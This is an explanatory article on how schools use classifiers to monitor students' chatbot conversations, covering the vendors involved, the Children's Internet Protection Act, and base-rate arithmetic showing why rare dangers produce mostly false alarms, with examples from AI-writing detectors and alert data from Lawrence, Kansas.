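# Base rates, false alarms and chilling effects when classifiers monitor students' AI use

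## Who scans students' conversations with AI, and what are they looking for?

Student activity monitoring is software that schools use to scan what students type, search, write or view on school devices and accounts. Gaggle (2021), a company that sells such software, told three US senators that it had been monitoring students for 12 years. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) puts Gaggle's reach at more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 school districts. For most of its history, monitoring software scanned emails, documents and web searches. More recently, the companies that sell it have extended it to students' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots, and some chatbot makers run checks of their own.

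The main tool for scanning students' conversations is the classifier, software that scores text for a category, such as self-harm, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A misuse classifier is built to detect AI use that is dangerous or breaks rules, including signs that the student may be at risk. The worst of these dangers are rare, and their base rate (the share of messages or students for which the danger is really present) can be so low that even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Students who know about the software may also stop asking questions they have every right to ask, which is known as a chilling effect.

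### One prompt, from keyboard to alert

In the winter of 2025–26, a student asked a chatbot to help draft an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly, which sells web filters and safety tools to schools, flagged the prompt, identified the student and told district officials (Klein, 2026, *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*). Every vendor processes such prompts in roughly the same stages.

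Monitoring software first has to capture the text. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, reviewed the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to American schools. Seven companies get access through the school's own accounts, four install software on school-issued devices, three use browser extensions, and three connect to services such as Google Workspace through a programming interface. Access to school accounts exposes email and documents but not ChatGPT conversations under a student's personal login, so capturing those conversations requires monitoring the browser or the device. Gaggle's Web Activity Monitoring takes screen captures of browser use, including chatbot conversations. Lightspeed Systems' *How K-12 Districts Can Monitor Student AI Use Without Blocking It* advertises a prompt-capture feature in the company's web filter.

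The classifier then scores what the software has captured. The crudest method matches the text against a list of keywords, which would catch the email to the mother but also an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Other models use the surrounding language, and Gaggle says its model can detect signs of distress that contain no obvious keyword.

A score does nothing until someone sets a threshold. Wherever they put it, each message ends up in one of four places:

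| | Classifier flags the message | Classifier leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Correct flag | Miss |
| **There is no danger** | False alarm | Correctly left alone |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. If 100 messages come from students in danger and the classifier flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. If it leaves 990 of 1,000 harmless messages unflagged, its specificity is 99%, and the remaining 1% is its false positive rate. Raising a given classifier's threshold for flagging messages reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse.

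Next, a person may review the flag before the school sees it. Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now* describes a moderator at the software company who decides whether the software made a mistake, and presents this as the typical arrangement. But only six of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied reported a human review team. Six is probably an undercount, because the researchers coded what websites disclosed in the first half of 2024, and a company may use human reviewers without mentioning them on its website. For example, they list Gaggle among the companies without a review team, but Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes a safety team that goes through rigorous training.

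Finally, the flag becomes an alert or a block. An alert usually goes to a school official and typically includes the student's name and the flagged text. A block involves only the software and the student. Securly calls this "deflection", and Klein gives two examples. A student who asks about the dose of a medication is advised to ask a trusted adult, and a student who wants an assignment done gets general information on the topic without the answer. A mistaken block deprives the student of an answer, while a mistaken alert can lead to a meeting with a counselor, a call home or a visit from a police officer, so it makes little sense to judge the two kinds of error by the same standard.

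### Three groups of watchers

The largest group scanning students' conversations with AI is the monitoring companies that schools hire, including Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly, Lightspeed Systems and Bark. Such companies now monitor most American students from kindergarten to twelfth grade, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by Gizmodo. Gaggle launched Web Activity Monitoring in early 2024, and it now covers Gemini and ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, GoGuardian (2025) extended Beacon, its self-harm and violence alert product, to chats on ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI. Securly followed that November with its AI Transparency Solution. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students' AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) quotes one vendor's sales pitch: "the risks of students using AI can literally be deadly".

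Other companies, including MagicSchool, SchoolAI and Brisk Teaching, build chatbots specifically for schools. These companies already hold the conversations, so they don't need separate software to capture them. Some districts prefer this arrangement because it is easier to oversee. Common Sense Privacy's *Why Denver Public Schools Restricted ChatGPT and Scaled Up MagicSchool* describes how Denver narrowed teachers' access to ChatGPT in early 2026, partly over oversight concerns, and made MagicSchool its only approved AI tool for students. The monitoring company Securly also runs its own chatbot, so the two categories overlap.

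The general AI companies' products reach students on quite different terms. Education Week (2026) reports that Google's Gemini is the only general chatbot open to school students of all ages. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default, and a district administrator can turn it on only for students aged 13 and over. Anthropic bars minors from Claude. OpenAI released a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, but it runs on personal accounts, outside the district's control. It sends warnings to parents, but too slowly, according to researchers cited in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026).

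When a student uses ChatGPT on a school laptop, both OpenAI's safeguards and the school's monitoring software may scan the conversation, with different thresholds and different people reviewing what is flagged. This overlap was common in Securly's data for December 2025 to February 2026, in which ChatGPT accounted for 42% of student interactions with AI, Securly's own chatbot for 28%, Gemini for 21% and other education products for 9%. The data cover only Securly's customers, so its own chatbot is surely overrepresented compared with national use. The shares also change quickly. In Securly's updated analysis, *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days*, Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT.

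Some districts have decided to keep students away from chatbots. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced sweeping restrictions for all ages soon after (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*). Such restrictions do not necessarily end the monitoring. Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools* reports safety alerts from more than 130 AI-related web domains, even in districts that block most generative AI. Lightspeed has an obvious interest in that finding, but a filter that blocks ChatGPT could plausibly miss some smaller sites.

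### What the classifiers are meant to find

GoGuardian's Beacon searches chats for signs of self-harm and of harm to others. Gaggle looks for both of these and for bullying. Districts that use Securly can also set their own rules about what students may ask, and in districts that do, most of what the software flags is unrelated to safety.

Klein's report on Securly covers nearly 1.2 million interactions in more than 1,300 districts. About one in five conflicted with a district's rules. Of the queries the software deflected, 95% were attempts to get a chatbot to do schoolwork. Games made up another 2%, sexual content a little under 1%, firearms or hunting about the same, and gambling, drugs and hate roughly 0.5% each. Separately, Securly flagged about 2% of all interactions as possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, but nobody had confirmed that each flag reflected a real danger.

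Klein gives the 2% as a share of interactions, whereas Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* gives it as a share of prompts. One conversation can contain dozens of prompts, so the two shares may differ, and anyone calculating a base rate needs to know which one the 2% is.

A classifier's task differs considerably from one target to the next, so grouping them all as misuse is misleading. When a student asks a chatbot to write an essay, the request itself usually breaks the rules, and a teacher who knows the assignment can check. A message about wanting to die is only a clue to the writer's state of mind, because the same words might come from a student in crisis, one writing a short story or one worried about a friend. Threats to other people are ambiguous in the same way, but they also involve a possible victim. With bullying, the chatbot is not the target, so the software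 has to work out whether the student is drafting a cruel message or asking what to do about one they received.

Requests for dangerous know-how are perhaps the most ambiguous. "Can you tell me how to shoot a gun" is one of the sample prompts that Lightspeed gave to Bloomberg, and Gizmodo reprints it as an example of what the software turns up. It could come from a student planning violence or from a 14-year-old about to go deer hunting for the first time. Securly's reporting puts firearms and hunting in a single category.

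### How common the monitoring is

The best survey figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that advocates for civil rights and civil liberties in technology. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) found that 89% of teachers, 87% of students and 50% of parents said their school, or their child's school, monitored students' online activity in the 2024–25 school year. The remaining parents split evenly between "no" and "not sure". CDT surveyed 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12, and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, and describes the samples as nationally representative. Teachers and students agree closely, so the parents' figure probably reflects how many parents know about the monitoring more than how common it is.

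These numbers describe monitoring in general, so they don't show that 89% of schools scan students' conversations with AI. CDT's definition includes logins, emails, searches and live views of a student's screen. A school where teachers can see open browser tabs therefore counts the same as one where a classifier scans every message. The survey also covers a school year that ended before GoGuardian and Securly extended their tools to chatbots.

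Among the 716 teachers who said their school monitors students, 90% said it does so on school-issued devices and 29% said it does so on students' personal devices. Half said the monitoring runs only during school hours, and 39% said it continues outside them. Monitoring looks more extensive in the vendors' own accounts. In O'Daffer and colleagues' analysis of company websites, 12 of the 14 companies reported monitoring around the clock wherever the student is, and five reported covering at least some activity on student-owned computers or phones. Ten said they use AI to flag activity, and the other four described an unspecified automated method. The researchers collected the websites between February and June 2024, so this evidence is also about the older monitoring of email, documents and browsing.

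Part of the gap between 12 of 14 companies and 39% of teachers must come from schools that buy a round-the-clock product and switch it off at night. Part may come from teachers who don't know what runs after they go home. Company descriptions can also mislead parents. Gaggle's privacy page says that it does not monitor personal devices or web browsers, but its Web Activity Monitoring product monitors browser use, and O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies that cover student-owned devices. One possible explanation for the discrepancy over devices is that Gaggle monitors school accounts even when students open them on home laptops.

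### Does the law require it?

School technology leaders have adopted broad monitoring at least in part because they believe federal law requires it, according to interviews by CDT. That law, the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in 2000, applies to schools and libraries that receive discounts on internet access or internal connections through the federal E-Rate program.

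The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers these rules and sets out schools' duties in a plain-language guide, *Children’s Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*. A school must run a filter that blocks obscene pictures, child pornography and pictures harmful to minors, and it must teach students about appropriate behavior online. After public notice and at least one hearing, it must also adopt an internet safety policy that includes "monitoring the online activities of minors".

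CIPA's filtering duty concerns pictures, so it has little bearing on a text conversation with a chatbot. The dispute is about "monitoring", which the statute doesn't define. On a broad reading, a district has to know what its students do online, and software is the practical way to find out. The education law firm AALRR tells districts that CIPA makes them responsible for monitoring students' online activities. A cautious district has good reason to favor this reading, because it must certify its compliance to get the discount, and staff can't check the screens of several thousand students with take-home laptops in person.

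CDT argues for a much narrower reading of CIPA. Laird and Venzke (2021), in *Comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology*, point to the Senate debate of June 2000, in which Senator Patrick Leahy imagined screens in the main reading room and adults "looking over their shoulder saying: What are you looking at?" They also cite a disclaimer, passed with the act, that nothing in the statute requires "the tracking of Internet use by any identifiable minor or adult user". They argue that teacher supervision, parental involvement and aggregate network traffic data could satisfy the law. They add that schools that misread the law pay for the extra monitoring themselves, since the FCC does not let them spend its funds on CIPA compliance. Minneapolis spent $355,000 on a tool that scans students' emails, chats and files.

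The text seems to favor the narrow reading. An alert that names a student and quotes what they typed is hard to describe as anything but tracking an identifiable minor, and the FCC's guide repeats that CIPA does not require tracking. But the disclaimer does not forbid tracking either, so CIPA leaves schools to decide whether to run a classifier over every chat. Monitoring students' own devices goes even further beyond what CIPA requires, because the FCC currently applies the law only to computers that the school or library owns.

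Both points may change. In June 2026 the FCC opened a rulemaking, *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), inviting comment on what "monitoring the online activities of minors" means and what privacy concerns such monitoring raises. The FCC also raised the possibility of extending CIPA to any device that goes online through a school's network, whoever owns it. None of the proposed changes had taken effect as of August 2026, according to AASA (2026), the school superintendents' association.

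## Why can an accurate classifier be wrong most of the time?

Federal law doesn't force schools to scan every chat, so a district has to judge how much the alerts would be worth. It most needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are real cases. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the classifier is right about students who are in danger and students who aren't, but a counselor who opens an alert doesn't know which group the student is in. To estimate how likely it is that the student is in danger, the counselor also needs the base rate.

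### One district, in whole numbers

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 10 are in real danger. The district's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and every flag goes to a counselor as an alert. Among the 10 students in danger, the classifier flags 9 and misses 1. Among the other 9,990, it wrongly flags 1%, or about 100. The counselor therefore receives about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. The positive predictive value is about 8%, which means roughly eleven of every twelve alerts are false alarms.

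Most of the software's alerts are false, even though it has not malfunctioned, because students who are not in danger outnumber those who are by 999 to 1. Wrongly flagging 1% of the larger group produces far more alerts than correctly flagging 90% of the smaller group.

An alert from this classifier is still informative. Before the software runs, a student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in danger. A flagged student has about a 1 in 12 chance, and an unflagged student about 1 in 9,900. The counselor has good reason to check on a flagged student but little reason to assume that the student is in danger.

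### The same calculation with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer and makes it easier to see what would improve it. The rule is simplest in odds, which here compare the number of students in danger with the number who are not:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

The part in parentheses is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a student in danger than a harmless one. In the district, the odds before an alert are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Multiplying the two gives odds of 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, which is the same 8% probability.

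Suppose the district wants to raise the share of its alerts that are real from 8% to at least half. The odds after an alert would have to be 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio would have to rise from 90 to 999. Better sensitivity alone can't achieve this, because even a classifier that caught all 10 students would have a likelihood ratio of 100 and a positive predictive value of 9%. The false positive rate has to fall from 1% to 90% ÷ 999, or about 0.09%, which means raising specificity from 99% to 99.91%. The classifier would then raise 9 false alarms and 9 real alerts.

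Better models can move a classifier in that direction, but only so far. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, a paper about software that detects AI-written text, explains the limit with a standard result from statistical decision theory. Imagine two sources of text and an ideal classifier that knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. The classifier will still make mistakes if both sources can produce the same text. When the two sources are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

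½ × (1 − total variation)

where total variation measures how different the sources are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never produce the same text. Schnell's two sources are human and AI writers, but the result applies equally to students in crisis and students who are fine. A message such as "I can't do this anymore" could come from either group, and no amount of training will change that. Because students in danger are so rare in the district, the bar there is even higher. A text makes danger more likely than not only if students in danger are more than 999 times as likely to write it as other students are.

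Schnell points out that adding to the text the best possible classifier is given can't make it less accurate and may make it more accurate. A classifier that scores a whole conversation therefore has a better chance of being right than one that scores a single line.

### When the danger is one in a million

The ratio of false alarms to real cases is much higher for planned attacks on schools. Suppose that 1 student in a million is planning an attack in a given year, and that the classifier has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9%, which means a tenth as many false alarms as in the first example. Among a million students, it would flag the one who is planning an attack and about 1,000 who are not. The district of 10,000 students would average about 10 false alarms a year and one real case a century.

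One in a million is probably too high for attacks that students carry out. Densley and Peterson (2026), in *Trends and Recommendations*, counted 35 active shooter incidents at American schools from 2000 to 2025, and in 28 of them the attacker was a current or former student. That is about one a year among roughly 50 million public school students, or about 1 in 46 million. The number of students who plan an attack must be higher, because a database of homicides leaves out plots that somebody stopped.

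Assuming perfect sensitivity is also generous, because a classifier can only flag what a student types. Densley and Peterson found that the attackers leaked their plans in 19 of the 35 incidents. Nine did so online, seven in writing and five in person, with some overlap. Software that relied on finding leaked plans in text would have missed more than half of the attackers, even if it detected every such leak.

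### Rates per message and rates per student

The examples so far count students, but a classifier usually scores messages, and one student can send thousands of them. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags only 1 harmless message in 10,000, a specificity of 99.99%. A harmless student who sends 2,000 messages in a year avoids a false flag only if the classifier gets all 2,000 right. If every message carries the same risk and the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9999^2,000, or about 82%. The other 18% of harmless students get at least one false flag.

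That is about 1,800 students in the district. Even if the classifier also flagged all 10 students in danger, only about 1 in 180 flagged students would be one of them. To keep the yearly false positive rate at 1% of students, as in the first example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 message in 200,000.

A volume of 2,000 messages is realistic for the older kind of monitoring. Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, counted an average of about 2,300 emails, document actions and browser actions per student over at most ten months in their comparison group. The number varied enormously between students, and heavy users run a much larger risk of being falsely flagged. A student with 10,000 messages a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

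The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that false flags are independent. A student writing a horror story may trigger the classifier ten times in an afternoon, while a classmate who only asks about algebra never does. The district would still have about 2,000 false flags a year, but they would fall on fewer students. If each affected student received ten, 200 students, or 2%, would be falsely flagged.

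In one study of AI-text detectors, false flags clustered only slightly on the same people. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays submitted to an American master's program, about five per applicant. Hardly anyone could have used a chatbot for the essays from 2020 to 2022, so practically every flag on them was false. With both detectors on their loosest settings, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020 and at least one essay from 6.4% of that year's applicants. If its errors had been fully independent, about 6.8% of applicants would have been flagged. Pangram flagged 2.8% of essays and 11.9% of applicants in 2022, compared with about 13% of applicants if its errors had been independent.

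So the errors accumulated almost as fast as the simple formula predicts. Students' chats probably cluster by subject more than the essays, which had different prompts, because a student can return to one subject for weeks.

### How rare are the dangers?

The figure of 10 students in danger was an assumption. In real data, the base rate ranges from about 1 student in 7 to 1 in tens of millions, depending on what the classifier is meant to find.

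The Youth Risk Behavior Survey is the best American source on suicide risk. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it every two years with a nationally representative sample of high school students, according to CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026). CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026) reports that 14% of students surveyed in 2025 had seriously considered suicide in the past year, 12% had made a plan and 6% had attempted it. About 1% had needed treatment from a doctor or nurse after an attempt.

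These rates change over time and differ between groups. The share who had seriously considered suicide was 22% in 2021, and in 2025 it was 18% among girls and 11% among boys. A classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity in both years would have had a lower positive predictive value in 2025 because fewer students were struggling.

Violence is harder to measure. *Report on Indicators of School Crime and Safety* (Irwin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives several federal figures. Three percent of students in grades 9 to 12 said in 2021 that they had carried a weapon, such as a gun, knife or club, on school property in the past 30 days. Schools reported about 5,000 students with firearms in 2021–22, or 10 per 100,000 students.

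A chat classifier is most likely to pick up threats, but the closest federal figure counts the people threatened. In 2020–21, 6% of public school teachers said that a student had threatened to injure them in the past year. That figure can't be converted into a share of students, because one student may threaten several teachers and others threaten only classmates. The pandemic had also closed many schools for part of that period. Recorded violence is common by comparison. Youth Today (2024) reports about 857,500 violent incidents in public schools in 2021–22, with at least one in 67% of schools.

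Counts of school shootings depend heavily on the definition, and there is no national standard. The advocacy group Everytown for Gun Safety counted at least 159 incidents of gunfire on school grounds in 2025 up to December 13, according to Facilities Dive. Its count includes every live round fired on, into or onto school property. The Violence Project's *K-12 School Homicides* counts only killings, so it lists just 398 incidents from 2000 to 2025.

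Most of those 398 incidents were not planned attacks on a school. Densley and Peterson put 363 of them outside the active shooter category, and the most common cause was a dispute that escalated. Only a quarter of the perpetrators in those 363 were current or former students, so scanning students' chats could not have revealed much about most of them.

The table converts the main figures into expected numbers for a district of 10,000 students. It also shows what share of alerts would be real if the classifier from the first example had the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for each target.

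| What the classifier is looking for | Base rate | Among 10,000 students | Alerts that would be real | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously considered suicide, past year | 14% | 1,400 | 94% | CDC |
| Made a suicide plan, past year | 12% | 1,200 | 92% | CDC |
| Attempted suicide, past year | 6% | 600 | 85% | CDC |
| Carried a weapon at school, past 30 days | 3% | 300 | 74% | Irwin and colleagues |
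| Needed treatment after a suicide attempt, past year | 1% | 100 | 48% | CDC |
| Had a firearm at school, per school year | 0.01% | 1 | 1% | Irwin and colleagues |
| Carried out an active shooter attack, per year | about 1 in 46 million | 0.0002 | 0.0002% | Calculated from Densley and Peterson |

The suicide and weapon-carrying figures are for high school students, so they would be too high for a district that also has elementary schools. The upper rows of the alerts column are certainly too optimistic, because many students who think about suicide never write about it on a school account.

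### At risk, or about to act?

The same classifier is right 8% of the time in the first example and 94% of the time in the top row of the table. Only the target changed, from the tiny group of students who are about to act to the large group who are at risk.

An alert is less likely to be real when the classifier covers a shorter period, because fewer students attempt suicide in that time. If 6% of students attempt suicide in a year, a high school district of 10,000 has 600 such students. If each makes one attempt and the attempts are spread evenly over the year, about 12 students will make an attempt in any given week, close to the 10 in the first example, and fewer than 2 will on any given day. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of alerts that are real falls from 85% for the year to about 9% for the week and under 2% for the day.

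Both targets are reasonable, but they call for different responses. A counselor can talk to a student who has had suicidal thoughts at some point this year, and little harm is done if the software was mistaken. Sending a police officer to the student's home at midnight makes sense only if the student may be about to act. Problems arise when people judge the software by the broad target but respond according to the narrow one. A vendor might fairly call an alert correct because the student had thought about suicide, while the principal takes it as a warning that the student may act tonight.

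A similar confusion can arise about violence. Densley and Peterson found evidence of suicidality in 26 of the 35 active shooters, or 74%. Like sensitivity, that figure is the share of known cases that showed the sign, so it does not mean that a suicidal student is likely to attack anyone. If about 14% of all students have seriously considered suicide, the likelihood ratio is roughly 74 ÷ 14, or about 5. Learning that a student is suicidal would raise the chance of an attack from about 1 in 46 million to about 1 in 9 million. The two measures of suicidality aren't identical, so the fivefold increase is a rough estimate, but no plausible correction would make suicidality a useful predictor of a school shooting.

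### What "95% accurate" can mean

Accuracy claims are hard to interpret without the base rate, and often without a definition of accuracy. For example, the study of Bark's software by Sumner and colleagues reports accuracy above 95% for severe self-harm alerts but doesn't define the term. That figure could mean at least three things, which lead to very different results in the district.

Overall accuracy is the share of all students, or all messages, that the classifier sorts correctly. At 95% accuracy, it gets 500 of the district's 10,000 students wrong. Only 10 students are in danger, so at least 490 of those errors must be false alarms. In the best case, the classifier flags all 10 students in danger and all 500 errors are false alarms, so about 2% of its 510 alerts are real. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate, so overall accuracy is close to useless for judging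 how well a classifier detects rare dangers.

If 95% is instead the share of alerts that reviewers confirmed, it is an estimate of the positive predictive value. That would be very impressive, because the district's classifier would have to raise less than one false alarm for its 9 real alerts, which requires a false positive rate about 200 times lower than 1%. But a reviewer at the software company sees the text and can confirm only that the student wrote about wanting to die. Only later events, or a person who talks to the student, can establish whether the student was in danger. The confirmed share also doesn't count the students the classifier misses. If the district set the threshold so high that the classifier flagged only the most obvious case, 100% of its alerts would be real, but it would miss 9 of the 10 students in danger.

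The third possibility is agreement with reviewers on a set of test messages, where the mix of messages matters. Schnell works through a detector of AI-written text with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When half of the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. When only 1% are, it flags 95 AI-written essays and 495 human-written ones out of 10,000, so 16% of its flags are correct. At the district's base rate of 0.1%, the same detector would be right about 2% of the time when it flagged something. A test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless messages is convenient for developers, but it can make a classifier look far more reliable than it will be in a school.

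Agreement can also be high by chance. Two reviewers who each flag a random 1% of messages will agree on 98% of them, because both leave nearly all messages unflagged. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, as these two reviewers would.

Even when two detectors agree well above chance, their agreement doesn't show that either is right. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled as AI-written. The two agreed on 88.2%, with a kappa of 0.76. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labeled the article as AI-written and GPTZero labeled it as human-written. The comparison can't show which detector was right about those 108 articles, or whether both were wrong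 about some of the articles they agreed on.

To check an accuracy claim, a district needs four counts: correct flags, missed cases, false alarms and harmless cases not flagged. It also needs to know whether the vendor counted messages or students, over what period, and how anyone determined which cases were real.

### AI-writing detectors, where the base rate is high

Teachers also use classifiers to find essays that a chatbot wrote. Here the base rate is higher, which makes a flag more likely to be correct. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, cites a College Board estimate that 84% of high school students surveyed had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. The share of essays that AI wrote must be lower, since using a chatbot to brainstorm also counts as use. DeJager also cites a 2025 national survey in which 43% of teachers in grades 6 to 12 said they regularly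 used AI-detection tools.

A study of admissions essays by Isley and colleagues comes close to a natural experiment on base rates. They ran a single version of GPTZero, at its strictest setting, on all the essays, so the detector did not improve between years. It flagged 0.7% of applicants in 2020. Chatbots were not yet available to the public, so essentially all of those flags were false, and the positive predictive value was about zero. In 2025, it flagged 56% of applicants. If its false positive rate stayed near the pre-ChatGPT average of 0.8%, at least 98% of the flagged applicants had submitted an AI-written essay.

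The classifier from the first example would benefit in the same way. Suppose 30% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, close to the share GPTZero flagged in 2025. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the classifier flags 2,700 AI-written essays and 70 human ones, so 97% of its flags are correct.

The best current detectors do better than that on human writing. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages all predated 2022. Three leading AI models wrote the others, either from a short prompt or by imitating a particular author.

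| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, short prompt | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, so larger tests are valuable. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, or 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.11%. Pangram's miss rate on AI-rewritten abstracts depended strongly on which version of the AI model rewrote them, so a school can't assume that last year's miss rate still holds.

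Other detectors are far worse. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100% across detectors tested on the same academic texts from before ChatGPT. DeJager's figures for detector errors, including a false positive rate of up to 50%, come from older studies. They don't describe the leading products of 2026, but they may still describe free tools that teachers find online.

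These error rates are so well documented partly because researchers can use texts written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Those texts are almost certainly human, so a flag on one is an error. Researchers have no similar cutoff date for self-harm classifiers. A harmless-looking message from 2019 may have come from a student in crisis, and they would need to know what happened to that student to find out.

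The threshold also has to fit the base rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution first choose a "policy cap", the highest rate of false positives or misses it will tolerate, and then compare detectors under that cap. Only one detector, Pangram, met a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy. Jabarian and Imas also tested thresholds that maximize the gap between the share of AI texts flagged and the share of human texts flagged, according to a research brief on the same study (BFI, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025).

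Maximizing that gap is reasonable when the two kinds of text are about equally common. It would be a bad way to tune a self-harm classifier in the district, where raising sensitivity by one percentage point would catch only 0.1 more students on average, while raising the false positive rate by one point would wrongly flag 100 more. Even under the strict 0.5% cap, the district would get about 50 false alarms and 9 correct ones.

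### Why a good average does not prove one student's guilt

Even if 97% of a detector's flags are correct, the probability that a particular flagged student cheated may be far from 97%, because that figure is an average over everyone the detector flags.

A teacher who has watched a student's earlier drafts take shape in class might put the chance of AI writing at 1% before any flag, or odds of 1 to 99. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises those odds to 90 to 99, so the essay is still slightly more likely to be the student's own. The flag is as strong as it is for everyone else, but the teacher started with better information than the average for all students.

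False positive rates also differ between kinds of writing. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 1% of blog posts and scientific passages but 10% of fiction. The likelihood ratio of a flag on a short story is therefore at most about 10. If 30% of the stories in a class were AI-written, nearly one in five flagged stories would be the work of a student who hadn't used AI. False positive rates can also depend on the writer's first language.

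Small error rates also add up across one student's assignments, as they do across messages. A student who submits 40 honest assignments in a year to a detector with a 0.3% false positive rate has about an 11% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent. At Pangram's rate of 0.02%, the chance is under 1%.

The meaning of a detector's score can also be unclear. Schnell describes an instructor who pastes in an essay and sees "98% AI-generated". That number might be an estimate of how much of the text resembles AI writing, a percentile relative to other texts, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage, though most people would read it as a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay. Even a true probability would depend on the share of AI-written essays that the developers assumed, which may differ from the share in the instructor's class.

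Partial use of AI makes a detector's result even harder to interpret. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) argues that a single score cannot separate AI-assisted prose from prose that AI wrote entirely, and that commercial detectors often flag both at high rates. A student who only asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar, perhaps with permission, can face the same suspicion as one who submitted a chatbot's essay. Some detectors have a "mixed" category for partial use, but it is much less reliable. Isley and colleagues found that, for the years before ChatGPT, counting Pangram's mixed labels as AI use raised its false positive rate per applicant from 0.2–0.5% to 6–12%.

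In Schnell's analysis, a text proves AI authorship only if no human could have written it, which is hardly ever true of an ordinary school essay. A high likelihood ratio can still be strong evidence and a good reason for a teacher to look further. The teacher then needs evidence about the individual student. DeJager reports that some teachers now ask students to show or explain how they did the work.

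## How many alerts turn out to be wrong?

Monitoring companies rarely publish their false alarm rates. Lurye (2025) reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, for the Associated Press (AP), that the public can see these rates only when schools track them. The little public evidence includes counts from a few districts, a digital rights group's analysis of flags on web browsing, and Securly's statistics on AI chats. All of it except Securly's statistics comes from the older kind of monitoring, which covers email, documents and searches.

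### Lawrence, Kansas

The clearest figure comes from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which began using Gaggle in November 2023. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. Lurye reports these figures from AP's analysis of data it obtained through a public records request.

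So officials considered a little over a third of the alerts to be real concerns. That is much better than the 8% in the hypothetical district, probably because Gaggle looks for many things that are far more common than a student about to act. Gaggle also says its staff check flagged material before a school sees it. If they did so in Lawrence, both the classifier and a human reviewer had wrongly let the nonissues through.

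Some of the nonissues may have been correct alerts by Gaggle's own standards. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* describes the three levels into which the company sorts what it finds. "Violations", such as profanity, are recorded without an alert. "Questionable content" produces a non-urgent alert to administrators. "Potential student situations" lead to an immediate phone call, text and email. The district's reply to a records request by Budington, in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, includes Gaggle's definition of questionable content, which covers references to suicide without an imminent threat and "graphic, violent, or sexual stories". Gaggle could therefore be following its own definition when it flags a horror story written for English class, even if the principal considers the alert a nonissue.

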